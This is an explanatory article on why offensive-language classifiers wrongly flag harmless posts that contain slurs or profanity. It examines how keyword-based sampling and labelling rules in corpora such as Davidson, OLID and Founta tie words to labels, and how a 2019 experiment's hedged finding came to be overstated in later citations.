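# Why classifiers label harmless text containing slurs as offensive: the role of keyword frequency in training data

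## Offensive-language classifiers and harmless uses of offensive words

An offensive-language classifier is a program that estimates from a post's text whether the post is offensive, abusive or hateful. Social media companies use classifiers to pick out posts for removal or human review, because people post far more than moderators can read, and researchers use them to measure how much hate speech circulates online. A well-documented fault of these programs is that they often flag harmless posts that contain a slur or a swear word. A common explanation is that such words appear so often in the offensive posts a classifier learns from that it comes to treat the word alone as sufficient evidence. Another possibility is that the number of times a word appears matters less than how strongly it is associated with the offensive label.

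One Reddit user recalled that a homeless man "called me a [ethnic slur] [homophobic slur] once while I was with my ex". Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, ran the comment through Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The comment scored 0.889, although the writer insults nobody and is describing an insult they received. A classifier would be likely to give such a score if it put a lot of weight on the two slurs and very little on "called me a", the words that show the writer is reporting an insult. A single score can't establish that, but Kurrek and her co-authors also scored random samples of comments, and those that discussed or reclaimed a slur scored about as high overall as the derogatory ones.

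To study such errors in bulk, researchers match posts against fixed lists of slurs and swear words. Any word on these lists counts as a keyword, whatever it means in the post. *Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) used 1,532 slurs from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech terms, and 298 additional swear words from a second list. A post is a harmless keyword use if it contains a keyword but human annotators judged it neither offensive nor abusive.

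### From labelled posts to a decision

To build the classifier described in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers to label about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. At least three people labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. The labelled posts that a model learns from are called its training corpus.

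A program then turned each tweet into a list of numbers. Most were weighted counts of the single words, word pairs and word triples in the tweet, and others measured things like readability, sentiment and the number of hashtags. Training adjusted a weight for each number until the weighted sums reproduced the human labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression converted each sum into a probability, and the tweet received whichever of the three labels had the highest probability.

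Many later classifiers start from BERT, a language model that Google trained on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on labelled examples of one task. BERT represents each word in context, so in principle it can distinguish "he called me a ..." from "you are a ...". But fine-tuning still only trains the model to match the labels, and does not require it to rely on what makes a text offensive. If another feature predicts the labels well enough in the training corpus, the model can use that instead. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

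A threshold converts the classifier's probability into a label. With two labels, the threshold is usually 0.5, and any text that scores above it is labeled offensive. Perspective flags the Reddit comment at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would let the comment pass, but presumably many real insults would pass too.

### Counting the mistakes

Researchers judge a trained model on a test corpus, a set of labelled posts that the model has not learned from. In 2019 the organisers of a competition named OffensEval had teams look for offensive tweets in a test corpus of 860. The best system, NULI, was a fine-tuned BERT. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don’t Be Abusive!*, list its scores together with the make-up of the test corpus, and the underlying counts follow from those:

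| | Model: offensive | Model: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: offensive | 179 (true positives) | 61 (false negatives) | 240 |
| Annotators: not offensive | 57 (false positives) | 563 (true negatives) | 620 |

A false positive is a harmless post that the model labels offensive, and a false negative is an offensive post that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag, 179 out of 236, or 0.758. Recall is the share of offensive posts that the model caught, 179 out of 240, or 0.746. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

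$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score is 0.752 for the offensive class and 0.905 for the "not offensive" class. The macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.829.

Macro-averaging counts every class equally, however few posts it has, so poor results on a rare class lower the score as much as poor results on a common one. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate speech, which made up only about 5% of the tweets, its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. A macro-averaged score also depends on the classification threshold. In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) fine-tuned BERT to sort insults by target (an individual, a group, or something else such as an organisation). Lowering the threshold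 for the two rarer targets from 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.2 raised macro-averaged F1 from 0.52 to 0.62.

These figures don't include how many of NULI's 57 false positives contain a keyword. The model wrongly flagged only 9% of the harmless tweets, but if few of those tweets contained a keyword, it could have flagged most of the ones that did. So researchers have to count harmless posts with keywords separately, or write some. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test posts, in which each harmless post is a slightly altered version of a hateful one.

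### Offensive, abusive and hateful

Whether a flag counts as a mistake depends on what the annotators were looking for, which differs between corpora. Offensive language is the broadest category. Its definitions depend on vocabulary and the reader's reaction, so profanity can count as offensive even when it targets no one. Abuse also requires intent. Caselli and colleagues define it as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend another person or group. Hate speech is narrower still. Röttger and colleagues define it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Protected characteristics include race, religion, disability and sexual orientation.

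Offensive text is often not abusive. In OLID, the corpus behind the OffensEval competition, profanity is enough for the offensive label, and one tweet with that label reads "I'm sorry but damn she is hot af". Caselli and colleagues relabelled OLID for abuse and judged 1,713 of its 4,640 offensive tweets, or 37%, not abusive. They also tested a simple program that flags any tweet containing one of 861 strongly offensive words. It reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.72 against the offensive labels and 0.66 against the abuse labels. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but it makes sense that a word list would find offence better than abuse.

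A model that flags the "damn" tweet is therefore right by OLID's labels but wrong by any definition that requires an insult. Researchers can also change what counts as offensive after the tweets have been labeled. Swamy and colleagues reduced the Davidson corpus's three labels to two by merging "offensive" with "hate speech", while Röttger and colleagues merged it with "neither". About 19,000 tweets are classified differently as a result.

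### Kinds of harmless keyword use

Existing taxonomies divide harmless keyword uses in slightly different ways, but five kinds cover most of the ground:

- Emphasis. The swear word adds force and insults nobody, as in "F*cking hell, what a day", from HateCheck. Some cases are a matter of dialect. In African American English "his ass" can simply mean "him", and *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), an analysis of Twitter's own abuse classifier, gives the example "I saw his ass at the store yesterday".
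- Reclaimed slurs. Members of the targeted group use the word to express solidarity or pride: "I'm the freshest [n-word] in the room", again from HateCheck. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, separate pride reclamation, which presents the word as an acceptable name for the group, from insular reclamation, where it signals camaraderie between members but remains an unacceptable name for the group.
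- Slur homonyms. These are ordinary words spelled like a slur. Hatebase includes "bird" and "charlie", and Davidson and colleagues collected plenty of innocuous tweets as a result. Among car enthusiasts the t-slur, a slur for transgender people, is short for "transmission", hence the Reddit comment "why not have a [t-slur] tattoo?"
- Quotation and counterspeech. The writer repeats somebody else's slur or objects to it, as in "[t-slur] is a slur please don't use it". The comment about the homeless man belongs here as well.
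- Discussion of the word itself. One Reddit user remarked that in the 1970s and 80s you could call someone the f-slur "with absolutely no recourse".

These kinds of harmless use overlap. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a test set from tweets by non-binary users for *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. In one tweet, the user tells "straight creators" to stop putting a certain slur in their edgy shows and films, which is both counterspeech and discussion of the word.

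Slurs often appear in harmless text. Kurrek and colleagues had annotators label 39,811 Reddit comments, each containing one of three slurs, and the annotators judged only 52% derogatory. That share is somewhat lower than it would be for Reddit as a whole, because the researchers deliberately sampled communities that support the targeted groups. Even so, only 553 of the comments were reclaimed uses.

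It is also hardest to judge whether a slur is harmless when its use may be reclaimed. In the same corpus, the two annotators disagreed on 68% of the comments eventually labelled reclaimed, against 9% of the derogatory ones. The researchers later reread 100 comments labelled derogatory from a satirical transgender forum, this time with each user's history and the full thread, and 44 of their new labels differed from the originals. Members of the targeted group also disagree with one another. Chance and colleagues asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators whether a moderation system should report posts containing slurs against their own groups, supposing the author belonged to the group. Agreement was between 0.17 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 is the level expected from random labelling and 1 is perfect. The annotators who checked HateCheck scored 0.93 on a similar measure, but those posts were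 written to be unambiguous. A classifier's error rate on reclaimed slurs from real posts therefore depends partly on who labelled them.

### Testing on someone else's corpus

Researchers usually test a classifier by training it on part of a corpus and scoring it on the rest. Both parts come from the same searches and the same annotators, so a shortcut that works on one will also work on the other, and the score will look good. In cross-dataset testing, researchers train a model on one corpus and test it on another that a different team collected and labelled, so a shortcut learned from the first may fail on the second.

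Across published studies, the most common drop in macro-averaged F1 when a model is tested on a second corpus is between 20 and 40 points out of 100, according to Yin and Zubiaga. Their earlier review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), reported somewhat smaller drops for fine-tuned BERT, from 2 to 30 points depending on the pair of corpora. Shortcuts are only one possible reason. If two teams define "offensive" differently, a model that has learned the first team's definition perfectly will still lose points on the second team's corpus.

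Four corpora of English-language tweets, all gathered at least partly by searching or filtering for chosen words, carry most of the evidence on keywords:

- Waseem and Hovy (2016): 16,914 tweets labelled as racism, sexism or neither.
- Davidson (2017): 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither.
- Founta (2018): 99,996 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.
- OLID (2019): 14,100 tweets labelled as offensive or not, which Caselli and colleagues relabelled for abuse under the name AbuseEval.

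### Who loses when harmless posts disappear

The people a slur targets are often the most likely to write it harmlessly, whether to reclaim it, recount being called it, or tell others to stop using it. Röttger and colleagues point out that a classifier that flags those posts penalises the communities moderation is supposed to protect. It also hinders people who are arguing against hate. Dorn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the toxicity classifier behind the New York Times comment section ranked tweets by contestants on a drag queen television show as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

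Chance and colleagues measured this mismatch for the n-word by comparing Perspective's scores on 100 posts with the share of Black annotators who would want each post reported. The average gap was 0.14 when the annotators assumed the author was not Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. Perspective scored every post at 0.40 or higher. Only six annotators judged the posts, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern matches other reports from Black users that platforms suppress their posts for containing the word and that they censor themselves to avoid this.

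## The 2019 experiment behind the claim

The idea that frequent keywords cause these false positives goes back to a paper that Swamy and colleagues presented in November 2019. They compared four Twitter corpora to find out which one produces a classifier that also works on the other three. Their main conclusion was that a training corpus with a larger share of offensive tweets generalises better. They mentioned keywords only in a short remark on a follow-up experiment, in which a classifier had flagged an unusually large share of the harmless tweets in the Davidson corpus.

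### Four corpora, two labels

The experiment used the Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta and OLID corpora. Waseem and Hovy had published only the tweets' ID numbers, and by 2019 11,112 of the original 16,914 tweets were still online. Only 17 of the 1,972 racist tweets remained, so the corpus in this experiment covers almost only sexism.

Swamy and colleagues trained on 80% of each corpus and tested on the remaining 20%, with the same mix of labels in both parts. Fine-tuned BERT beat a linear classifier and two older neural networks on every corpus, so they used BERT for the rest of the study.

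The corpora have different labels, so the researchers reduced each set to two, offensive and harmless. They counted racism, sexism, Davidson's "hate speech" and "offensive", and Founta's "hateful" and "abusive" as offensive. Everything else counted as harmless, including Founta's spam. Under this division, 26% of the Waseem and Hovy tweets are offensive, as are 32% of those in Founta and 33% of those in OLID. The paper gives 77% for Davidson, but the share is 83% when the tweets labeled hate speech, which that figure leaves out, are included.

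They then tested each model on all four corpora. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-averaged F1:

| Trained on | Waseem and Hovy | Davidson | Founta | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.904 / 0.876 | 0.563 / 0.530 | 0.721 / 0.582 | 0.672 / 0.598 |
| Davidson | 0.772 / 0.693 | 0.964 / 0.935 | 0.926 / 0.916 | 0.751 / 0.685 |
| Founta | 0.728 / 0.605 | 0.832 / 0.756 | 0.942 / 0.934 | 0.786 / 0.745 |
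| OLID | 0.711 / 0.627 | 0.825 / 0.731 | 0.925 / 0.916 | 0.800 / 0.774 |

On Davidson, the OLID model reached an accuracy of 0.825 and an F1 of 0.731, against 0.964 and 0.935 for the model trained on Davidson itself. Because 83% of the Davidson tweets are offensive, a program that labelled every tweet offensive would have a slightly higher accuracy than the OLID model, at 0.832. Its macro-averaged F1 would be only about 0.45, since it would never recognise a harmless tweet, so the OLID model had learned something that transfers to Davidson. *PersonaHate* (2026), which describes a way to generate artificial training posts, lists this kind of poor transfer as a common failure of hate speech detectors.

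The evidence for the paper's main conclusion is fairly thin. The Davidson model transferred best to Waseem and Hovy, but it only tied with the OLID model on Founta and did clearly worse than the Founta model on OLID. Davidson is also the only one of the four corpora that is mostly offensive, so the effect of its share of offensive tweets is hard to separate from the effect of anything else unusual about it.

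The OLID model scored 0.916 on Founta but only 0.774 on the held-out OLID tweets. So the scores depend heavily on how hard the test corpus is, not just on what the model learned. Swamy and colleagues suggested instead that the two corpora contain similar tweets, because the search terms used to collect OLID also match about 6,600 tweets in Founta. But that is under 7% of Founta's almost 100,000 tweets, whereas the same terms match about 87% of OLID.

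### What the OLID model flagged

For the follow-up, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on OLID again and ran it over the other three corpora in full. They wanted to see how other teams' labels compare with OLID's, for instance whether the tweets that Founta's annotators considered abusive are the kind that OLID's annotators considered offensive. The model's macro-averaged F1 on the OffensEval test corpus was 0.817, good enough for second place in the competition.

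| Corpus and original label | Tweets | Flagged as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 2,910 | 42.96% |
| Waseem and Hovy: neither | 8,185 | 20.22% |
| Davidson: hate speech | 1,430 | 84.13% |
| Davidson: offensive | 19,190 | 86.89% |
| Davidson: neither | 4,163 | 30.63% |
| Founta: hateful | 4,965 | 78.11% |
| Founta: abusive | 27,150 | 97.34% |
| Founta: normal | 53,851 | 9.23% |
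| Founta: spam | 14,030 | 8.72% |

The model flagged 30.63% of Davidson's "neither" tweets, or about 1,275 of them, which is more than three times the 9.23% rate for Founta's "normal" tweets. The Founta rate is about what a model like this gets on test tweets from the dataset it was trained on. For example, the OffensEval winner NULI wrongly flagged 9% of OLID's harmless test tweets.

On Davidson, though, the model missed about 2,740 tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, more than twice the number of false positives. The corpus has five times as many offensive tweets as harmless ones, so even a 13% miss rate produces many errors.

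Swamy and colleagues wrote that the high rate at which the model flagged "neither" tweets "may be attributed to the data collection techniques" behind the corpus, since Davidson's team had searched Twitter for words from a hate speech lexicon. They also pointed to profanity in the "neither" tweets, and saw a milder version of the problem in Waseem and Hovy's harmless tweets. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but they did not report testing it, either by counting keywords in the flagged and unflagged tweets or by deleting the keywords and running the model again.

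They did publish tags for the type and target of the supposed offence, which might have separated plain swearing from insults. But these tags seem to cover every tweet with a given label, including those the model didn't flag. The model flagged only nine of the 17 racist tweets, yet the target percentages for that label are all multiples of 1/17. So we can't tell from the tags what was in the flagged tweets.

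Some of the 1,275 flags may be correct under the labeling rules of OLID, the dataset the model learned from. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OLID, counts any profanity as offensive. Davidson and colleagues asked their annotators to consider context as well as words, and one of their "neither" tweets begins "He's a damn good actor" and goes on to celebrate an openly queer actor getting a lead role. A model that applied OLID's definition perfectly would flag that tweet, which would be an error by Davidson's labels. To the extent that profanity explains the 30.63%, the cause may be a disagreement between two sets of annotators rather than a shortcut the model learned.

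Researchers still match the labels this way. *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification* (2024) treats Davidson's "neither" as equivalent to OLID's "not offensive". *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges Davidson's "hate speech" and "offensive" into one class, but describes this as a simplification to keep in mind when comparing datasets.

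### How "may" became "most"

Yin and Zubiaga's 2021 review summarises the experiment much as the original paper does, concentrating on the drops in F1 and the share of abusive posts in each corpus. In their 2022 paper on keywords, they write that a model trained on OLID mislabelled "most non-offensive instances with keywords" in Davidson, and that the researchers attributed this to the high frequency of keywords there. The original paper said only that keyword frequency "may" be the reason, and its 31% error rate was for all harmless tweets, not just those with keywords.

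The 2019 paper doesn't support "most", because it never separates the "neither" tweets with keywords from those without. But Yin and Zubiaga did count them for their own study. Using their two word lists, they found a keyword in 3,992 of the 4,163 "neither" tweets and none in the remaining 171. If all 1,275 flagged tweets contained a keyword, the model mislabelled

$$\frac{1275}{3992} \approx 32\%$$

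of the harmless keyword uses. That is the maximum. The minimum comes from assuming that the model flagged all 171 tweets without a keyword, which leaves 1,104 flagged tweets with one, or 28%. By the authors' own word lists, then, the model mislabelled somewhat less than a third.

A narrower list, without slur homonyms such as "bird", could give a higher share. If such a list still matched all 1,275 flagged tweets but fewer than 2,550 "neither" tweets overall, "most" would be right. Davidson and colleagues published a shorter version of the Hatebase list because so few of the tweets matched by the full list were hate speech. But the 2019 paper gives only percentages for whole classes, so readers can't calculate the share for a different list from its results.

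Different labels could also raise the share of harmless keyword uses that the OLID model mislabelled. Swamy and colleagues mention an earlier finding that annotators had labelled 2,161 Davidson tweets in African American English as offensive or hateful when the writers were using the n-word informally, to signal that they belonged to the group. If those tweets count as harmless, and the model flagged 87% of them, as it did with Davidson's offensive tweets generally, the share rises to about half. The 87% is a guess, but the example shows roughly how much the share depends on the annotators.

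### More than a word filter

The same counts rule out the simplest version of the keyword explanation, in which the model flags every tweet that contains a word on the list. A program that did this would flag about 96% of the "neither" tweets and over 99% of the offensive ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The OLID model flagged 31% of the "neither" tweets and 87% of the offensive ones, and let through at least 2,717 harmless tweets that contain a listed word. It must therefore have used something other than whether a tweet contains a listed word.

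That doesn't mean the classifier used the words' context. It might have got the same result by relying on its own shorter list of words, for instance by flagging tweets with the b-word and ignoring tweets with "bird". To find out, researchers would have to compare its results on offensive and harmless tweets that contain the same word, but the published percentages don't allow that.

### Frequent in which corpus?

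Yin and Zubiaga are referring to a high frequency of keywords in Davidson, the test corpus. But the common explanation for false positives is about keyword frequency in the training corpus, and the 2019 experiment provides no support for it.

The model that made the errors was trained on OLID, a corpus with few keywords. By Yin and Zubiaga's lists, keyword intensity is 15% in OLID (2,054 of 14,100 tweets), compared with 99% in Davidson (24,563 of 24,783). Swamy and colleagues searched OLID for Hatebase's sexist and racist terms and got only 55 and 567 hits, respectively. Keyword dependency, a strong association between keywords and the offensive label, can still occur when the keywords are rare. In OLID, 72% of tweets with keywords have that label, compared with 26% of the rest.

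The frequency of keywords in a test corpus can't affect what a model has learned, because training is over by then. What it can affect is how many chances the model gets to make a particular mistake. Let $k$ be the share of harmless test posts that contain a keyword, $p_1$ the share of those posts that the model flags, and $p_0$ the share it flags among harmless posts without a keyword. The overall false positive rate is

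$$\text{false positive rate} = k\,p_1 + (1-k)\,p_0$$

For Davidson, $k$ is 0.96. For Founta it is only 0.08, since 5,517 of the 67,881 normal and spam tweets contain a keyword. If the OLID model flags 32% of harmless keyword uses and 7% of other harmless tweets in both corpora, the formula gives a false positive rate of 31% for Davidson and 9% for Founta, which are the rates that Swamy and colleagues found. So the difference in the share of harmless tweets that contain a keyword could explain the whole gap.

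The real rates probably differ between the corpora, because the keywords do. Founta's are mostly general swear words, while slurs about gender and ethnicity are also very common in Davidson. Still, the calculation shows how the frequency claim could plausibly be true. Davidson contains so many harmless keyword uses that any tendency to flag them produces many false positives. The calculation doesn't explain why a model would have that tendency. Testing whether keyword frequency in training is responsible would require comparing models trained on different corpora, and the tagging experiment used only one.

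## How collecting and labelling posts ties words to the offensive label

A model can learn that a keyword signals offence only if the keyword and the offensive label tend to occur together in its training data. How often they do depends on how people use the word, which posts the researchers collected, and what they told annotators to count as offensive.

### Why researchers search for words

Offensive posts are rare. In their 2021 review, Yin and Zubiaga put them at less than 3% of social media content, and Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, give a range of 0.1% to 3% depending on the type of abuse. At 3%, annotators would have to read about 155,000 random tweets to find 4,640 offensive ones, the number in the OLID dataset. OLID's annotators read only 14,100, because the researchers had searched for tweets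 more likely to be offensive. According to Yin and Zubiaga, all existing social media corpora of this kind rely on targeted sampling, usually a search for keywords or for users who are likely to post hate.

A keyword search makes the keyword more frequent in the corpus, but it doesn't by itself make the keyword a better sign of offence. By Bayes' rule, the share of offensive posts among the selected posts that contain a word $w$ is

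$$P(\text{off} \mid w, \text{selected}) = P(\text{off} \mid w) \times \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{off}, w)}{P(\text{selected} \mid w)}$$

If researchers select posts only because they contain $w$, offensive and harmless posts with that word have the same chance of selection. The fraction is then 1, and the share of these posts that are offensive is the same as on the platform.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 300 of 1,000 tweets with a certain swear word are offensive. A random sample of 100 of them would contain about 30 offensive tweets, so the share would stay at 30%. If researchers instead keep only angry tweets, they might keep 60% of the offensive tweets but only 10% of the harmless ones. That leaves 180 offensive and 70 harmless tweets, so 72% of the tweets with the swear word are now offensive. A model trained on this corpus would learn a much stronger association between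 the word and the offensive label than exists on the platform, even though the corpus contains fewer tweets with the word.

### Searching with a list of slurs

Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase and found tweets from 33,458 users. They downloaded these users' timelines, which held 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a Hatebase term. By majority vote, crowd workers labelled about 5% of the sample as hate speech, 76% as offensive but not hate speech, and 16.6% as neither.

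So the list was bad at finding hate speech but quite good at finding tweets that people call offensive. The workers were also unanimous on about 70% of the tweets that a majority called offensive, but on only about a quarter of those that a majority called hate speech.

Every sampled tweet had to contain a listed term, so a model can learn little from the corpus about how tweets with such terms differ from tweets without them. It can learn which terms usually go with which label. Slur homonyms such as "bird" and "charlie" tend to appear in tweets labelled "neither". The n-word spelled with a final "-er" generally goes with the hate speech label, while the spelling with a final "-a" appears in both tweets labelled hateful and tweets labelled only offensive. The annotators tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist words as only offensive.

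The selection depended on the user as well as the word, because the tweets came from people who had already used a listed term at least once. That probably gives extra weight to people who habitually use slurs and swear words, including those who quote rap lyrics. It's unclear whether this makes the words look more or less offensive than they are on Twitter generally.

A search like this also misses insults that contain no listed word. In *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue that existing corpora make it hard for models to learn such abuse. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own classifier and recommended looking for hateful training data that doesn't contain particular keywords.

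### Lists that age

Someone who puts a word on a slur list usually has one of its meanings in mind, but a search for the word returns posts that use any of them. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for words that began with an ordinary meaning, later acquired an insulting one and still have both, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". They pooled nine lists of offensive words, including Hatebase, and had 6,696 distinct words after cleaning. Of these, 2,503 had both a derogatory and a neutral definition in Wiktionary and met limits on frequency and ambiguity.

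That suggests more than a third of the words on such lists have a harmless sense, but the estimate is unreliable. The researchers used a language model to classify, from dictionary definitions, whether each of the 2,503 words had both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. With one prompt, 2,427 words met this test, but with another only 522 did. The final lexicon has 19 words, including "curry", "tart" and "swine", because the researchers also required evidence that the meaning had changed over time. A search for "curry" will find recipes as well as insults, and a list compiled before "snowflake" became an insult will miss insults that use it.

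Franzese and colleagues also cite the Davidson study for a 76% false positive rate in keyword matching, but that figure is the share of tweets that annotators called offensive and not hateful. About 95% of the matches were wrong if the aim is to find hate speech, and only about 17% were wrong if the aim is to find offensive language.

Training corpora also get old. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) still used OLID, which was released in 2019.

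### Starting from random tweets or neutral phrases

Founta and colleagues tried to avoid the bias of a pure keyword search. Over 11 days in spring 2017, they saved all 32 million tweets that Twitter's public feed provided, about 1% of all traffic, and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. The first version of their corpus consisted of 70,000 tweets drawn at random and 10,000 from what they call a boosted sample. Each tweet in the boosted sample contained at least one word from Hatebase or a second list of offensive words, and a sentiment program had rated it strongly negative.

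Without the boosted sample, the corpus would have contained little abuse. When the researchers compared 10,000 random tweets with the 10,000 boosted ones, only about 4% of the random tweets were abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of the two samples combined.

A negative tweet with a swear word could enter the corpus through either the sentiment-filtered sample or the random one, while a cheerful tweet with the same word could enter only through the random one. Any sentiment filter would probably cause this problem, but the paper doesn't break the labels down by word, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

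Zampieri and colleagues collected the tweets in OLID using search terms that are not offensive. They tested nine terms on 300 tweets and dropped those that returned few offensive tweets, such as "they are" (5.9%) and "medical marijuana" (none). In the full corpus, the share of offensive tweets ranges from 21% for "you are" to 38% for "liberals". A setting that returns tweets Twitter had flagged as unsafe gave a higher share, 59%, but by the paper's description of the sampling, it supplied only about an eighth of the corpus.

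These searches don't single out tweets with particular slurs or swear words, yet most OLID tweets containing one of these words are labelled offensive. Twitter's filter may have contributed a little, but OLID's labelling rule on profanity is a more likely reason.

### What the instructions say about words

The four Twitter corpora differ in their instructions as much as in their searches:

| Corpus | How the researchers found tweets | What the guidelines say about offensive words | Annotators |
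|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Slurs and terms about minorities, plus a few prolific users | Using a sexist or racial slur counts as hate speech | Experts |
| Davidson | Hatebase terms in users' timelines | A word alone doesn't make a tweet hate speech | Crowd workers, three or more per tweet |
| Founta | Random tweets, plus negative tweets with a listed word | Profanity that shows intense emotion can be abusive | Crowd workers, five per tweet |
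| OLID | Neutral phrases, political terms and Twitter's "unsafe" flag | Any profanity is offensive | Crowd workers, two or three per tweet |

A slur is enough for a tweet to be labelled hate speech under the Waseem and Hovy guidelines, which Yin and Zubiaga reproduce in their review, and a swear word is enough for the offensive label under OLID's rule. Even careful annotators who follow these rules exactly will therefore produce data in which the words are tied to the labels.

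Founta's definition of abusive language covers strongly impolite language "using profanity" that can "show intense emotion". Taken literally, the definition includes "F*cking hell, what a day", which HateCheck treats as harmless. The researchers first offered separate labels for offensive, abusive and aggressive posts, but merged all three under "abusive" because annotators confused them so often.

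Davidson and colleagues asked annotators to consider context and warned them that a single word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech. They don't report a similar warning for the "offensive" label, which covers three quarters of the corpus. Even for hate speech, the instruction didn't always work. One tweet labelled as hate speech called for a boycott of a sports team over its racist name, and another complained that curiosity is a "b*tch". The researchers suspect that the annotators skimmed these tweets and picked out words that looked hateful. They also cite an earlier study of racism against Black people on Twitter, in which 86% of the tweets categorised as racist got that label because they contained offensive words.

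High agreement between annotators is weak evidence that they considered the context of a slur. The crowdsourcing platform gave the Davidson corpus an agreement score of 92%, but two annotators who judged each tweet only by the slur in it would also agree with each other.

### What annotators can't see

Whether a slur is an insult often depends on who wrote it, and annotators usually don't know who that was. Zampieri and colleagues stored no information about the people who wrote OLID's tweets, and they replaced usernames in the tweets with placeholders. This protects privacy, but annotators have to guess from the text whether a slur is reclaimed.

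Crowd workers may also know little about the community whose posts they label. Of Founta's annotators, 48% were from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States. The paper doesn't report how well they knew English, and African American English in particular, so it's unclear how many would have recognised a friendly use of the n-word.

The Davidson corpus contains 2,161 tweets in African American English that use the n-word informally. If annotators had labelled them "neither", that class would have grown by about half, from 17% of the corpus to 26%, and the tweets would have been good training examples of harmless uses of the n-word. Their actual labels instead train a model to treat such uses as offensive.

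In a 2019 experiment, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. So at least some of the association between the dialect and the offensive label comes from what annotators didn't know, rather than from what the author meant.

Models learn this association. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes classifiers trained on five Twitter corpora and tested on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. The classifiers tended to label the African American English tweets abusive at substantially higher rates, whatever their training corpus. Yin and Zubiaga point out that nobody had labelled the tweets in this kind of test, so attributing the whole difference to bias assumes that abuse is equally common in both groups of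 tweets. That might not be true, though it would be surprising if a real difference in abuse accounted for a consistent gap across five corpora.

### How often the label follows the word

The four English corpora come with few published figures for individual words. A corpus in Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's two official languages, has them for every search word. Ranasinghe, Anuradha and colleagues (2022) collected 10,000 tweets with 35 search terms and used OLID's definition of offensive. Ten native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree labelled the tweets after several training sessions and a pilot round. Overall, 42% of the tweets were offensive, but the share varied enormously between words:

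| Search word, in translation | Offensive tweets |
|---|---|
| "you" (one of several forms) | 79% |
| "foolish" | 75% |
| the b-word | 67% |
| "cow" | 60% |
| "old" | 51% |
| "dog" | 40% |
| "mate" | 14% |
| "wow" | 12% |

A pronoun is the best predictor of the offensive label in this corpus, ahead of the b-word. Four words that the researchers translate as "you" range from 46% to 79%, presumably because some forms of address are much ruder than others. A model trained on this corpus could learn to rely on a pronoun even though it is not a slur.

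Rates for individual words can also be unreliable. Ranasinghe and colleagues randomly split their corpus into training and test tweets. Among tweets containing one of the words for "you", 54% were labelled offensive in the training set and 27% in the test set. A model might therefore learn an association that doesn't hold in the rest of the corpus.

Offensive words are a much weaker signal in *COLD*, a Chinese corpus. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built it from 37,480 comments about race, gender and region on the platforms Zhihu and Weibo. They searched mostly for topics and the names of groups, such as "gender bias" or "Black people", but also for some slurs. They then checked the 5,323 comments in their test corpus against a public list of 14,000 sensitive words. Based on their reported accuracy figures, about 44% of the comments with a listed word were offensive, compared with about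 33% of those without one. When OLID is checked against Yin and Zubiaga's lists, the figures are 72% and 26%.

The difference may be partly due to the word list, which includes words like "drugs" and "rape" that appear in ordinary discussion. But the topics matter too, because people who argue against prejudice often have to mention it. Deng and colleagues found that some strongly offensive words frequently occur in what they call anti-bias comments. In one harmless comment in the corpus, the writer asks why people still assume that rape victims are women. Anti-bias comments make up 21% of the harmless comments in the test corpus, so a search by topic can bring in a lot of the counterspeech that would help a model learn to tell harmless comments from offensive ones.

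The classifier that Deng and colleagues trained on COLD got only 38% of the anti-bias comments right. The way they labelled the training comments may have contributed. They had people label 500 comments, then trained a classifier on those and used it to label more. They sorted the newly labelled comments into batches by score, checked about 10% of each batch, and accepted the whole batch if at least 90% of the checked labels were correct. A classifier that consistently mistakes a small group of comments for offensive ones could pass this check, and its mistakes would then become training data for the next classifier.

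### Equally common words with different labels

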